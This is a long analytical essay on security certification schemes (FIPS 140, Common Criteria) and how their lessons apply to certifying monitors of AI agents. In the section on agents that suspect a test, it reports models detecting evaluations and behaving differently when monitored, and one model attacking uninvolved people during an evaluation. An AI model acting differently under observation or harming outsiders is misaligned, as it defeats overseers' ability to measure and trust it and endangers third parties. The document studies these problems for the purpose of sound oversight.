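The algorithm tests in FIPS 140 avoid most of these difficulties. In a known-answer test, the tester supplies an input whose correct output is already known. For example, the SHA-256 algorithm turns "abc" into a string that begins ba7816bf. A module that produces anything else fails, and nobody needs to interpret the result. Under FIPS 140-2, modules also had to run such tests on themselves whenever they powered up. The two cases below show how a module could pass and still be faulty.

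In December 2013 OpenSSL, the project behind a widely used free encryption library, announced a fatal bug in its validated module. The bug affected Dual EC, a random number generator that many people by then suspected of containing a backdoor. NIST had withdrawn its support for Dual EC that September. Stephen Checkoway and Matt Green of Johns Hopkins University had found that OpenSSL's version could not work at all in ordinary use. It had still passed the official algorithm tests "several hundred times", counting later validations and other platforms.

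A generator of this kind computes random-looking numbers from a secret starting value. The same starting value always produces the same numbers, which makes a known-answer test possible. FIPS 140-2 also required the module, in ordinary use, to compare each block of output with the one before, in case the generator had got stuck. The first block had no earlier block to match against, so the module stored it for comparison and passed on only the blocks that followed.

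Setting the first block aside would have spoiled the known-answer test, because the output would have started one block late. OpenSSL therefore gave the module a test mode that skipped this step. The code for the step stored the first block but then failed to update the generator's internal state, so in ordinary use the module stopped and reported an error that the generator was stuck. The laboratories' tests never reached the faulty code, so running them several hundred times could not reveal the bug.

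The bug did little harm. It disabled the generator without making its output guessable, and OpenSSL concluded that nobody had ever used it. LWN, a Linux news site, suggested that leaving Dual EC broken might be the best defence against its backdoor. But a single attempt to use the generator normally would have exposed a fault that formal testing had missed for years.

The second case was more serious. YubiKeys are small devices that people plug into a computer to log in or sign files. According to Yubico's *Security advisory YSA-2019-02* (2019), two firmware versions of its FIPS series kept a store of random values for cryptographic operations. When the device powered up, it ran the self-tests that FIPS required, which left some predictable data in the store. The first operations after power-up used this data as if it were random. Once the device had used it up, it refilled the store with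 random values.

The effect depended on the operation. ECDSA, a common type of signature, needs a new secret random number for each signature. On the affected devices, up to 80 of that number's 256 bits could be the same every time, and an attacker who collected several signatures might have been able to work out the private key. Yubico did not consider the loss of randomness significant for RSA keys. The company found the fault itself in March 2019, shipped corrected firmware from 30 April, replaced affected devices and knew of no attacks. The certification of the two faulty versions was revoked. Yubico's products outside the FIPS series did not have the problem.

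So a buyer who chose the certified YubiKey over the ordinary one got a weaker device, because of a test meant to make it safer. This shows that an examiner should look at what a test leaves behind, though one case doesn't show that self-tests do more harm than good.

Both faults could easily occur in agent monitoring. A vendor might give its monitor a test interface that lets a laboratory feed in recordings, bypassing the software that normally collects logs. The laboratory would then have no evidence about that software, just as the OpenSSL tests gave none about the code that stored the first block. A fault like the YubiKey one could arise if an operator adds a rule before an examination to stop alerts from a test account reaching the night shift. If nobody removes the rule afterwards, the system will keep discarding alerts from that account, including real ones.

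### Replaying recorded violations

Replaying recordings of agents is the closest thing to a known-answer test for a monitor. The fixed input is a recording of an agent breaking a rule, and the expected output is an alert. The laboratory can repeat the test exactly, run thousands of cases in a day and give every vendor's monitor the same cases.

The results are weaker evidence than they are in cryptography, however. An encryption algorithm mixes its inputs so thoroughly that most programming errors produce wrong answers for almost every input, so a modest number of correct answers is strong evidence that the implementation is correct. A monitor, especially one built on an AI model, can be right about 299 violations and wrong about the next, so the laboratory can only estimate how often it will be wrong.

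Suppose the monitor misses a share p of violations. Its chance of flagging any one of them is 1 − p, and its chance of flagging all n in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided the cases are independent. The laboratory wants enough cases that a monitor this poor would get through without a miss no more than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

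For p = 1%, this is −2.996 / −0.01005, or about 298.1, so the laboratory needs 299 cases. For p = 0.1%, it needs 2,995. If the monitor flags all 299, the laboratory can state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. This means that a monitor with a miss rate of 1% or more would have had at most a 5% chance of flagging them all. If the monitor misses one case, the laboratory needs 473 cases in total to support the same claim.

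The formula has conditions that a vendor could break without falsifying any result.

The laboratory would have to count every attempt. A monitor that misses exactly 1% of violations has about a 5% chance of catching all the violations in a set of 299. If its vendor could try 20 different sets and submit the best result, the chance of at least one perfect run would rise to about 64%. The laboratory would also have to keep its cases secret and replace them regularly, because a vendor that saw the recordings in advance could train the monitor to pass on those 299. Cryptographic tests don't need this secrecy. A vendor can know that the SHA-256 hash of "abc" begins with ba7816bf, because the easiest way to pass the whole set is still to implement the algorithm correctly.

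The cases must also be independent. Suppose a laboratory writes 30 scenarios and makes ten slightly different recordings of each. If the monitor always treats the ten versions alike, the 300 cases provide only as much information as 30. Even if the monitor misses none, the laboratory can conclude only that the miss rate is below about 10%.

The hardest condition to meet is that the recorded violations resemble the ones the monitor will face. The confidence figure applies only to violations like those sampled. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 23% depending only on how they generated the test violations. At the lower rate, the monitor would have a better than one-in-five chance of missing none of 299 cases, and at the higher rate it would have almost no chance.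 Whoever chooses the recordings therefore has great influence over whether the monitor is certified.

No source of test violations is obviously neutral. An operator's own incident files contain only violations that somebody noticed, which tend to be the ones that are easier to detect. Violations staged by a laboratory will reflect what its staff thought of and probably what was easy to record, just as Patel's evaluators test a router more thoroughly when their own computer starts the connection. A violation spread over two hundred harmless-looking steps takes much more work to stage than a single forbidden command, so the test set is likely to contain fewer violations of that kind. A certificate should list the types of violation and the number of cases of each, because a total of 299 cases might include only 12 of the type a customer worries about most.

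A laboratory would also have to replay harmless activity. A monitor that flags everything would get a perfect score on violations.

### Planting violations in live work

Replay checks only the monitor. To test the whole chain, an examiner could plant cases in live traffic. For instance, the examiner might run a script under the agent's account that opens a decoy password file, and see whether anyone intervenes.

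This would test the stages that replay skips. If the script runs on a machine that sends no records, the case exposes the gap in coverage. The examiner's list of planted cases is a record that the agent did not write, which Zhao requires for any check of coverage. The alert arrives in the reviewers' ordinary queue, so the result reflects their real working conditions.

Planted cases are also a more direct test of the claim a customer usually wants to check. In an example constructed by Zhao, a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Someone reviewing documents would find an approval step in the agent's configuration. But for one email, the only approval on record is a confirmation in the agent's own chat window, and the server that should issue approvals has no record of one. Zhao distinguishes the configuration, which shows what an agent could do, from the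 record of a run, which alone shows what it did. The same distinction applies to the monitoring system. A planted case tests whether a reviewer actually pauses the agent within ten minutes, as a written procedure may require.

The drawback is that only a small number of cases can be planted. Each one takes reviewers' time and has to be harmless even if nobody stops it, and if cases are too frequent, reviewers start treating alerts as drills. The table assumes 20 planted cases a month.

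| Claim about the share missed | Cases needed with no misses | Time at 20 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 6 weeks |
| Below 5% | 59 | 3 months |
| Below 1% | 299 | 15 months |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 12½ years |

A whole monitoring system will probably miss some violations anyway. The system in the earlier example stopped 67% of violations in time. With 100 planted cases, an examiner could estimate such a system's rate to within about nine points either way, which is accurate enough to tell a system that stops two-thirds of violations from one that stops 90%.

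The two methods therefore suit different parts of a certificate. A laboratory can use replay to measure the monitor precisely and compare it with competing products. Planted cases can show roughly how well one customer's whole system works. If a monitor flags 99% of replayed violations but the operator catches only half of the planted ones of the same types, the fault is probably in log capture, the reviewers or the means of stopping the agent. The examiner can then look for the stage at which the cases were missed.

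### Agents that suspect a test

A router behaves the same way in a laboratory as it does elsewhere, unless it is designed to do otherwise. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. An AI agent may notice signs that it is being tested and act differently as a result, even if nobody designed it to look for them.

Replay partly avoids this problem because the agent has already acted and cannot respond to the examination. The problem arises when a laboratory runs a live agent under the monitor to see how they interact or to collect new recordings.

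The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one such test, an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model can consider this possibility without acting on it, but 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same research, adds that models sometimes changed their behaviour depending on whether anyone was monitoring them.

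Suppose a laboratory gives an agent 299 opportunities to break a rule and finds no violation that got past the monitor. By the formula, undetected violations should occur on fewer than 1% of such opportunities. But if the agent suspected a test in 96% of the trials, only about 12 trials show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. Twelve trials without an undetected violation only support a rate below about 22%. The laboratory would need to run nearly 7,500 trials to get 299 in which the agent suspected nothing. This assumes that the laboratory can always tell when the agent suspects a test, but an agent may not write down its suspicion.

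This calculation assumes the worst case, in which a model's behaviour depends entirely on whether it suspects a test. How much suspicion matters is disputed. In tests after a security incident, newer models behaved better than an earlier one, Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Anthropic has looked inside its models for the influence of such awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's finding that treating the situation as a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the company gave little or no indication of whether those choices were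 better or worse than the model would otherwise have made.

The incident with Mythos 5 suggests that agents don't always behave better in tests than in ordinary work. During an AISI evaluation, the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the test. An agent that thinks its situation isn't real may behave worse than it would in ordinary work, or take less trouble to hide what it does. Recordings from such an agent could make a monitor look better than it is, because the violations would be unusually obvious.

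A laboratory therefore can't correct for test awareness by adding a margin to its results, because it doesn't know which way to adjust them. It could try to measure the effect by running the same tasks with obvious signs of a test and with as few signs as possible, then comparing the number of violations and the share that the monitor flags. If the agent behaves similarly in both conditions, its suspicion that it is being tested matters little, even if it suspects this 96% of the time. Otherwise, the results apply only to the agent's behaviour in tests, and the certificate should limit its claim to that.

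## Searching for flaws nobody listed

Every test described so far checks for a problem somebody had already thought of. To find other problems, Common Criteria has a separate activity called vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN), in which evaluators look for ways to break the product.

For the imaginary router, the evaluators start by searching public vulnerability databases and research papers for mentions of the router and each component they know it contains. Suppose they learn that an older version of its encryption library crashes when it receives an oversized message. They hypothesize that anyone on the network could crash the router the same way, and their penetration test is to send it such a message. At most levels they also draw hypotheses from the vendor's design documents, and at the higher levels from the router's source code.

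When an attack works, the evaluators score it by the time, skill, equipment, access and inside knowledge it required. If the score exceeds what an attacker at the certificate's assumed level could manage, they record a residual vulnerability and the router still passes.

### The assumed attacker

AVA_VAN has five levels, and each EAL includes one of them.

| AVA_VAN level | Included in | What the evaluators search | Attacker the product must resist |
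|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EAL1 | Public sources | Basic |
| 2 | EAL2 and EAL3 | Public sources and design documents | Basic |
| 3 | EAL4 | The same, plus source code or its equivalent | Enhanced-basic |
| 4 | EAL5 | The same, more methodically | Moderate |
| 5 | EAL6 and EAL7 | The same, more methodically | High |

A vendor can add a higher AVA_VAN level to a lower EAL, but the headline grade shows this only as a plus sign, as in "EAL4+". The plus can also stand for other additions, such as the flaw-handling requirement that SanDisk added for its USB stick, so a buyer has to read the documents to find out what was added.

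Evaluations against US Protection Profiles assume a basic attacker, whom Patel describes as having limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. Products that need certificates tend to attract more capable attackers. But some evaluators have also missed attacks that a basic attacker could easily carry out. Patel gives the example of a certified terminal for entering bank-card PINs, which researchers defeated with an attack nobody had hypothesised, using a small hole in the case and a paperclip.

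The search also depends on names. If the vendor doesn't disclose that the router contains an old encryption library, the evaluators can't look up that library's known flaws. For unknown flaws, the methodology can prescribe only a process, so the depth of the search depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. (Patel says this is the part of evaluation furthest from the author's own laboratory work.)

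Security chips get a much deeper search than routers, and researchers have still found serious flaws in them.

### Keys with too little randomness

An RSA key pair starts from two large secret prime numbers. Their product is part of the public key, and the system is secure only if nobody can work out the primes from it. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) reported that a software library from the chip maker Infineon generated primes with too little randomness. The library built them from a formula, probably to save time on slow chips. In a 512-bit key, each prime was 256 bits long but had only 99 bits of randomness.

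This flaw, known as ROCA, let anyone with a public key of certain common lengths compute the private key without touching the chip. *Public disclosure*, from the researchers' laboratory at Masaryk University, CRoCS, estimated that the computing time for a 2048-bit key would cost $20,000 to $40,000. In a random sample of about 130,000 Estonian citizens, 55% of the ID-card keys came from the faulty library.

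Nemec and colleagues had neither the library's source code nor its compiled code. They generated large numbers of keys on the chips, divided the primes by small numbers, and noticed that the remainders were not spread as they should have been. They write that Infineon supplied the library for certification only in compiled form. If so, the evaluators could not have read the formula in the source code, but they could have generated keys and examined them, as the researchers did.

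### Signatures that took a telling amount of time

The other three flaws concern the secret number used to make each ECDSA signature, which the YubiKey self-test fault had made partly predictable. If a chip takes slightly longer to process some numbers than others, an attacker who measures the differences can learn about those numbers and eventually work out the private key. Cryptographers call this kind of unintended leak a side channel.

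*TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2020) examined trusted platform modules, the components that protect a computer's most important keys. The researchers timed signatures on ordinary computers and found that signing time depended on a secret number in both a certified STMicroelectronics chip and Intel's firmware equivalent. They recovered private keys from both. STMicroelectronics confirms in *Information on ECDSA signature generation* that the researchers alerted it and that it then released certified firmware updates.

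Minerva is a group of similar flaws that became public at around the same time. One affected product was the Athena IDProtect smartcard. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) traces its weakness to another certified item, a cryptographic toolbox from Atmel. The toolbox's Security Target describes a secure set of functions and a fast set, which offers no protection against certain side channels. The card's developers probably used the fast set by mistake.

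Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, found that the time taken by one step in Infineon's ECDSA software varied with a secret number. To make a working copy of somebody's login key, an attacker would need physical access to the device for a few minutes, technical skill, and equipment that Roche prices at about €10,000.

The table gives each flaw's certificates, history and reach. The certificate counts for TPM-FAIL and Minerva come from Janovsky and colleagues, who searched the public records for related products.

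| Flaw | Certificates held | How long it went unnoticed | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA | Common Criteria EAL5+ and FIPS 140-2 | About 5 years, from 2012 at the latest | At least tens of millions of devices |
| TPM-FAIL (STMicroelectronics chip) | Common Criteria EAL4+ and FIPS 140-2 Level 2 | About a year after a 2018 certificate | 6 certificates with matching firmware |
| Minerva (Athena card) | Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2 | About 7 years after a 2012 certificate | 32 certificates that refer to the affected firmware, not all confirmed vulnerable |
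| EUCLEAK | Common Criteria with AVA_VAN 4 or 5 | 14 years, from 2010 to 2024 | About 80 certificates, and every YubiKey 5 with firmware before 5.7 |

The EUCLEAK figure of "14 years and about 80 evaluations" is accurate, but it probably represents fewer than 80 separate failures. Roche's appendix lists 83 certificates and 27 maintenance updates from 2010 to 2024. The certificates fall under only 35 reference numbers, and one group of chips accounts for seven of them. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the same laboratory usually handles a product's re-evaluations. Roche demonstrated the full attack on only two products, found strong evidence in two more, and inferred that the rest were vulnerable because they share software. Infineon neither clearly confirmed nor denied the wider list, but it wrote a patch.

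If each evaluation had an independent 5% chance of noticing the flaw, the chance that all 83 would miss it would be 0.95⁸³, or about 1.4%. With 35 independent searches, it would be about 17%. So either the chance per search was well below 5% or many of the searches repeated the same checks, and both are plausible.

### Missed, or out of reach?

All four flaws appear to have been in scope. They affected key generation or signing, which are central functions of a security chip, and none required an attacker the evaluation had clearly ruled out. They differ in how much searching it would have taken to find them.

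TPM-FAIL is the clearest example of a flaw that certification missed. The Protection Profile explicitly included timing side channels, and cryptographers had known about such attacks for years. The researchers found this one by timing the chip from outside, which a laboratory could also have done.

It seems evaluators could have caught Minerva too, if Janovsky and colleagues are right about its cause. The toolbox's Security Target contained a warning about the fast functions, so the card's evaluator needed to check which functions the card called. The toolbox certificate could have been accurate even though the card built on the toolbox was insecure.

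A search of public sources would not have found the ROCA flaw, because nobody had published it, but the literature did contain a clue. Nemec and colleagues point to an earlier published method for generating primes on smartcards that resembles Infineon's, except that it picks a random value where Infineon used a constant. That method does not have the flaw. An evaluator who compared the two might have asked about the constant, and one who studied enough keys could have seen the pattern. Evaluators were free to make either check, but the evaluation method did not require them to.

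EUCLEAK was much harder to find. Roche noticed early on that the step took a varying amount of time, which was surprising in such a sensitive operation. However, Infineon had added a countermeasure that disguised the secret number by multiplying it by a random one, which turned out to be too small. Roche also quotes a 2020 paper that describes this type of calculation as safe, as far as its authors knew. An evaluator who saw the variation could therefore have had good reasons to accept it. Roche says that laboratories see the source code during evaluation, which differs from what Nemec and colleagues report for the RSA library, though the two accounts may concern different evaluations. Even with the source code, proving that the variation mattered could have taken longer than a laboratory had. Roche worked on the project over two years, with long breaks, and at one point gave it up with no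 intention of returning.

### What a limited search is worth

The defence of vulnerability analysis is that it was meant to find only some flaws. Patel argues that evaluators with an honest list of components will reliably catch easy-to-find flaws and those inherited from known faulty software. This is useful because certified products contain such flaws. Janovsky and colleagues matched certified products other than smartcards to a public vulnerability database, and found that about 41% of the matching vulnerabilities were public before the product received its certificate. One vendor issued an update three years after certification to fix three vulnerabilities that had been public before the product was certified.

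The 41% figure suggests that laboratories could improve the simplest part of the search before anyone asks them to repeat Roche's work. It is not a rate of evaluator error, because the researchers matched products partly by name and could not tell whether a flaw lay outside the evaluated boundary.

The four chip flaws are also a biased sample. When an evaluator finds a flaw and the vendor fixes it before certification, the details stay in the unpublished technical report. Outsiders see only the flaws that got through, so they cannot calculate what share the evaluators catch. (Janovsky and colleagues do find that products with deeper vulnerability analysis tend to have less severe flaws.)

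Ansper (2017) pointed out in slides about ROCA that no certification programme can rule out unknown flaws. *TPM-FAIL* concludes that even certified devices need further scrutiny from researchers and industry as knowledge of these attacks grows. A product with an undiscovered flaw can still be useful. Roche advises people to keep using affected YubiKeys rather than no key at all, because the keys still protect against phishing, which is far more common than attacks by skilled people with oscilloscopes.

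### Describing the search on a monitoring certificate

For agent monitoring, replayed recordings and planted cases test for violations that somebody has listed. An examiner would also need to search for weaknesses that nobody has listed, which would probably be harder than for routers. Patel notes that people discover the characteristic failures of machine-learning components and cannot specify them in advance.

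A search of public sources would also contribute less. Janovsky and colleagues found only two distinct vulnerabilities on public record for all certified smartcards, because that industry rarely uses the public database. Agent monitors are new and may not have much of a public record either.

The Common Criteria's model of an attacker would need to change if the attacker could be an AI agent. Time is a poor measure of such an attacker's strength, since a thousand copies can do a thousand hours of work in one hour. A certification scheme could instead state how much the agent is assumed to know about the monitor and how many attempts it gets before somebody responds.

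Whatever attacker the scheme chooses, "the laboratory performed vulnerability analysis" would tell a customer very little. A more useful entry might read:

> Four examiners from an outside laboratory, two of them new to the product, spent 30 working days searching for unlisted flaws. They had the source code, the alert rules and a copy of the system that they could modify. They chose their own targets, but the vendor excluded the intervention tools. They found five weaknesses, and the vendor has fixed four of them.

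Who searched matters because a second search by the same people may add little, as the long run of certificates for products with the EUCLEAK flaw suggests. The number of days spent searching gives the customer some idea of what the examiners could have found, since a 30-day search would probably miss a flaw that took Roche two years to find.

Access to a product can matter as much as the time spent examining it. Roche could not choose the secret keys inside a YubiKey, so he began with a programmable smartcard that had a similar chip and allowed this. Source code alone would not have replaced the card. Someone examining a monitoring system would similarly benefit from a copy that shows why it raised or withheld an alert.

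Examiners' freedom to choose their targets can affect whether they find a flaw. Roche first looked for a weakness in a different part of the signature calculation, found none, and moved on to the step with the odd timing. An examiner whose contract covered only the first part would have had to stop there and report no findings. In financial auditing, if management keeps an auditor away from records that could matter, the auditor must qualify the opinion or decline to give one. A monitoring certificate could at least list what the vendor placed off limits. The laboratory would not have to publish the weaknesses themselves.

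An account of effort still doesn't show how good the examiners were, and a vendor could pay for 30 days of mediocre work. Patel also doubts whether buyers would read a more detailed certificate. One way to get a measure of results is to have two teams search separately and compare their lists. Suppose the first team finds 12 weaknesses, the second finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's weaknesses, so it probably finds about half of all those present, which puts the total at

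12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together the teams found 16 different weaknesses, so about four remain. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. The estimate will be too low if some weaknesses are hard for everyone to find, as EUCLEAK seems to have been, because a weakness that both teams miss doesn't affect any of the three numbers.

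## What the levels measured, and whether higher ones meant safer products

A buyer choosing among thirty products is unlikely to read thirty accounts of how examiners searched for flaws. An EAL condenses much of that information into one number.

### What each step up adds

Each examination requirement in an EAL has its own scale. The table shows the step Common Criteria assigns to each EAL on nine of these scales. A dash means the EAL does not include the requirement.

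| Requirement | EAL1 | EAL2 | EAL3 | EAL4 | EAL5 | EAL6 | EAL7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of interfaces | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Description of the design | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Source code or its equivalent | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Formal model of security policies | – | – | – | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Coverage of the vendor's tests | – | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
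| Depth of the vendor's tests | – | – | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| The laboratory's own tests | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Search for flaws (AVA_VAN) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Control of versions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The three testing rows are the same for EAL3 and EAL4. EAL4 mainly adds more documents, including source code, and a deeper search for flaws. From EAL2 to EAL6, the laboratory must run its own tests on the product and repeat a sample of the vendor's tests. At EAL7, it must repeat all of the vendor's tests.

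The top levels add formal methods, which describe a product in mathematical notation so that people can prove things about it. At EAL6, the vendor might write a formal model of the rule that no program on a smart card can read another program's data. At EAL7, the vendor also describes the interfaces and the high-level design formally, which in practice limits the level to products with a narrow security function. Even at EAL7, the proofs do not cover the code that runs, as Beckert, Bruns and Grebing point out in a discussion paper that Janovsky and colleagues cite.

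At the lower Common Criteria levels, a vendor may be able to raise a product's EAL by supplying more evidence about the same product, but to move a FIPS 140 module from Level 2 to Level 3 for physical security, the vendor has to change the module itself.

### Two products at EAL4

Suppose a firewall and a smart card both hold EAL4 certificates. The firewall's vendor claims it filters traffic and logs administrators' actions. The card's vendor claims it protects its keys even from a thief with a well-equipped laboratory. The shared grade means that evaluators saw source code for both products, but a buyer has to read both Security Targets to learn that the claims have almost nothing in common.

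The assumed attackers may differ too, since vendors of chips and cards often add AVA_VAN 5 to an EAL4 evaluation. An EU act on digital identity wallets, reproduced by Lexaris, calls for this combination for the hardware that protects a wallet's keys.

Products of the same type can also be hard to compare. Kaluvuri and colleagues counted the security requirements claimed for databases and operating systems at EAL4, and found large differences. Conforming to a Protection Profile reduced the differences, but they were still considerable. Most of the products that matched closely were versions of the same product or came from the same vendor.

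### Testing the levels against known flaws

Products with higher EALs may still have been safer on average. Janovsky and colleagues tested this with all 5,356 certificates they found on the official Common Criteria portal (1,631 active and 3,725 archived). They matched the certified products to the National Vulnerability Database, a public US list of known flaws.

The database has its own catalogue of product names. For each certificate, the researchers' software looked for a catalogue entry with the same vendor, a compatible version number and a similar name. Two of the researchers checked its matches for 100 randomly chosen certificates and found that 89% of the matches were correct. That figure doesn't account for matches the software missed. Only 684 certificates, or 13%, matched any catalogue entry, and 362 had at least one recorded vulnerability.

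The researchers left smart cards out of the rest of the study because the database lists so few of their flaws. This excluded one of the main product types that undergo the deepest vulnerability analysis, along with many of the chips and cards whose flaws were described earlier.

For the remaining products, they calculated rank correlations, which measure whether products that rank higher in one ordering also tend to rank higher in another. A rank correlation runs from −1 (the orderings are exact opposites) through 0 (no tendency either way) to +1 (the orderings are identical). It suits EALs because it uses only their order, so it doesn't assume that the step from EAL1 to EAL2 is as large as the step from EAL4 to EAL5.

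Take five imaginary products at EAL1 to EAL5, whose flaws have average severities of 9.1, 7.5, 8.2, 6.0 and 6.8 on the usual scale from 0 to 10. Ranked from mildest to most severe, they come 5th, 3rd, 4th, 1st and 2nd. The differences *d* between each product's two ranks are 4, 1, 1, 3 and 3, and their squares add up to 36. With no ties, the correlation for *n* products is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 36) / (5 × 24) = −0.8.

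In this example, severity falls strongly as the EAL rises. The real figures were much closer to zero. An asterisk marks those that failed the study's test for a negative link, which allowed a 1% risk of a false positive.

| Level of | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| EAL as a whole | −0.02* | −0.28 |
| Range of items under version control | −0.07 | −0.35 |
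| Control of versions | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03* | −0.33 |
| The laboratory's own tests | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Description of interfaces | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Security objectives | −0.07 | −0.14* |
| Derivation of security requirements | −0.07 | −0.12* |
| Flaw handling | +0.06* | +0.14* |

Products with higher EALs did not have noticeably fewer recorded vulnerabilities, but their vulnerabilities tended to be less severe. Janovsky and colleagues call the significant correlations with severity strong, though "moderate" seems closer. If the data followed a bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of −0.28 would mean that the product with the higher EAL had the less severe vulnerabilities in about 59% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

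Version control, vulnerability analysis and test coverage were more closely linked to severity than the EAL as a whole. But average severity can be calculated only for products with at least one recorded vulnerability, and the reported significance of the EAL figure suggests a sample of only about 190. At that size, each correlation has a margin of error of roughly ±0.14, so the ranking of the requirements means little. The requirements also tend to rise together because vendors choose them in bundles, so it is hard to tell which ones matter.

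### Why the correlations don't show that evaluation worked

Products with higher EALs could have milder flaws even if evaluation made no difference. Suppose operating systems tend to stop at EAL2 and have severe flaws because they are large and exposed to the internet, while small encryption devices tend to reach EAL4 and have milder flaws. Severity would fall as the EAL rose, but because of the type of product, which statisticians would call a confounder. The vendor could be another confounder, since a company that carefully tracks every source file may write better software and would also easily meet the version-control requirements.

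Under-reporting is a different problem, because a product with no recorded vulnerabilities may be secure or may be so obscure that nobody has looked. The row for flaw handling suggests how much this could matter. Janovsky and colleagues report no positive associations, but they tested only for negative ones. Their p-value of 0.994 for the number of vulnerabilities corresponds to about 0.006 in a test for a positive link with better flaw handling, which would have passed their threshold. The link probably arises because vendors with a procedure for receiving reports and issuing fixes also publish more of what they learn, so their products look worse in a public database.

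The software also counted every flaw in a product, including those outside the evaluated boundary. One certified network camera was evaluated on the assumption that no attacker could connect a malicious device to its local network. A flaw in how the camera handled traffic from that network would still have counted against its level. Janovsky and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that buyers generally expect a certificate to cover the whole product.

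Certified products appear to have similar types of mistake to other software. The most common were buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, followed by failures to check input. The eight most common types in an earlier study of open-source software were all among the fifteen most common in certified products.

Kaluvuri and colleagues had searched the same vulnerability database by hand about a decade earlier, checking database products and operating systems certified at EAL4 with additions. Among the database products, 25% of those whose vendors kept the certificate up to date had a known vulnerability, compared with 85% of the others. Both groups were certified at essentially the same level, so the level cannot explain the gap. The comparison probably rests on few products (their chart shows 13 database products at this level), and they do not claim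 that the vulnerabilities affected the evaluated configurations. Still, it suggests that what a vendor does after certification may matter more than a step up in EAL.

### The American case for one standard

By 2011, some of Common Criteria's supporters in industry were also unhappy with how vendors used it. *Common Criteria* (2011), a discussion paper subtitled "Embrace, Reform, Extend", argued that vendors had drawn the boundaries of their Security Targets to suit their own products, which confused customers and weakened governments' recognition of each other's certificates. The paper proposed that vendors, laboratories and governments jointly write more Protection Profiles, with requirements objective enough that every laboratory would reach the same verdict.

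The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the US scheme, stopped accepting EAL-based evaluations in 2013, according to *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing*, a guide by the vendor Black Box. The guide lists the difficulty of comparing products as a drawback of EALs.

Exact conformance largely solves that problem, because products certified against the same profile face the same mandatory requirements and tests. NIAP also makes it harder for vendors to avoid awkward requirements by choosing a convenient profile. According to *Understanding Policy Letter 12 Core Functionality*, by the evaluation laboratory atsec, the profile must cover the main purpose for which the vendor markets the product. NIAP may also ask why a product with wireless connectivity has not been evaluated against the wireless requirements.

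Patel notes that the United States gives up graded depth of evaluation. A vendor that wants a deeper evaluation cannot add it to the certificate, because the standard forbids additions to an EAL under exact conformance. Keyfactor's *Common Criteria Evaluation* warns that evaluations against the newer shared profiles may list "EAL 1" as their package, which readers can mistake for a poor grade when it is what the profile specifies.

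Some American buyers still need more than the common standard. Rolf (2025), in *US NIAP Overview*, describes a separate programme that protects classified systems with layers of certified products. The programme can require a product to support secure options that the profile does not require, and NSA's *CSfC Components List* makes some of these mandatory for listing. So the United States sets a higher bar for some uses, but products meet it through additional protections rather than a deeper examination.

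The approach also depends on someone having written a suitable profile. Rolf, who directs NIAP, reported 52 profiles and 81 product evaluations in the 2024 fiscal year, with network devices making up 48% of the evaluations. A new kind of product, such as an agent monitor, would have to wait for a new profile or fit an existing one.

### The European case for grades

Governments have found it easier to trust each other's certificates at low levels. In January 2009, NIAP still recognised foreign certificates up to EAL4. The worldwide arrangement now covers evaluations only up to EAL2, optionally with flaw handling, according to Common Criteria India. Some European countries recognise higher levels among themselves.

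A likely reason for the cap is that deeper examinations depend more on judgement. The 2011 discussion paper noted that the common methodology did not define the evaluator's work for some high-level requirements, because there was no agreed guidance. Kaluvuri and colleagues mention concerns that laboratories in different countries were inconsistent and that national interests could affect their impartiality. A government that accepts a foreign EAL2 certificate relies mostly on standard checks, but to accept an EAL6 certificate it would also have to trust the skill of a laboratory it doesn't supervise.

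*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) nevertheless kept two grades, "substantial" and "high", when it created EUCC, the EU's own Common Criteria scheme. Under Article 4, reproduced by Glama, a substantial certificate covers AVA_VAN levels 1 and 2, and a high one covers levels 3, 4 and 5. The grade therefore depends on how hard evaluators tried to break the product, not on the whole bundle of requirements in an EAL.

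The Commission argues that the depth of evaluation should match the risk. An applicant has to document the product's intended use and its risks, and the certification body should check that the chosen level suits them. A small-office router and a passport chip need not be evaluated to the same depth.

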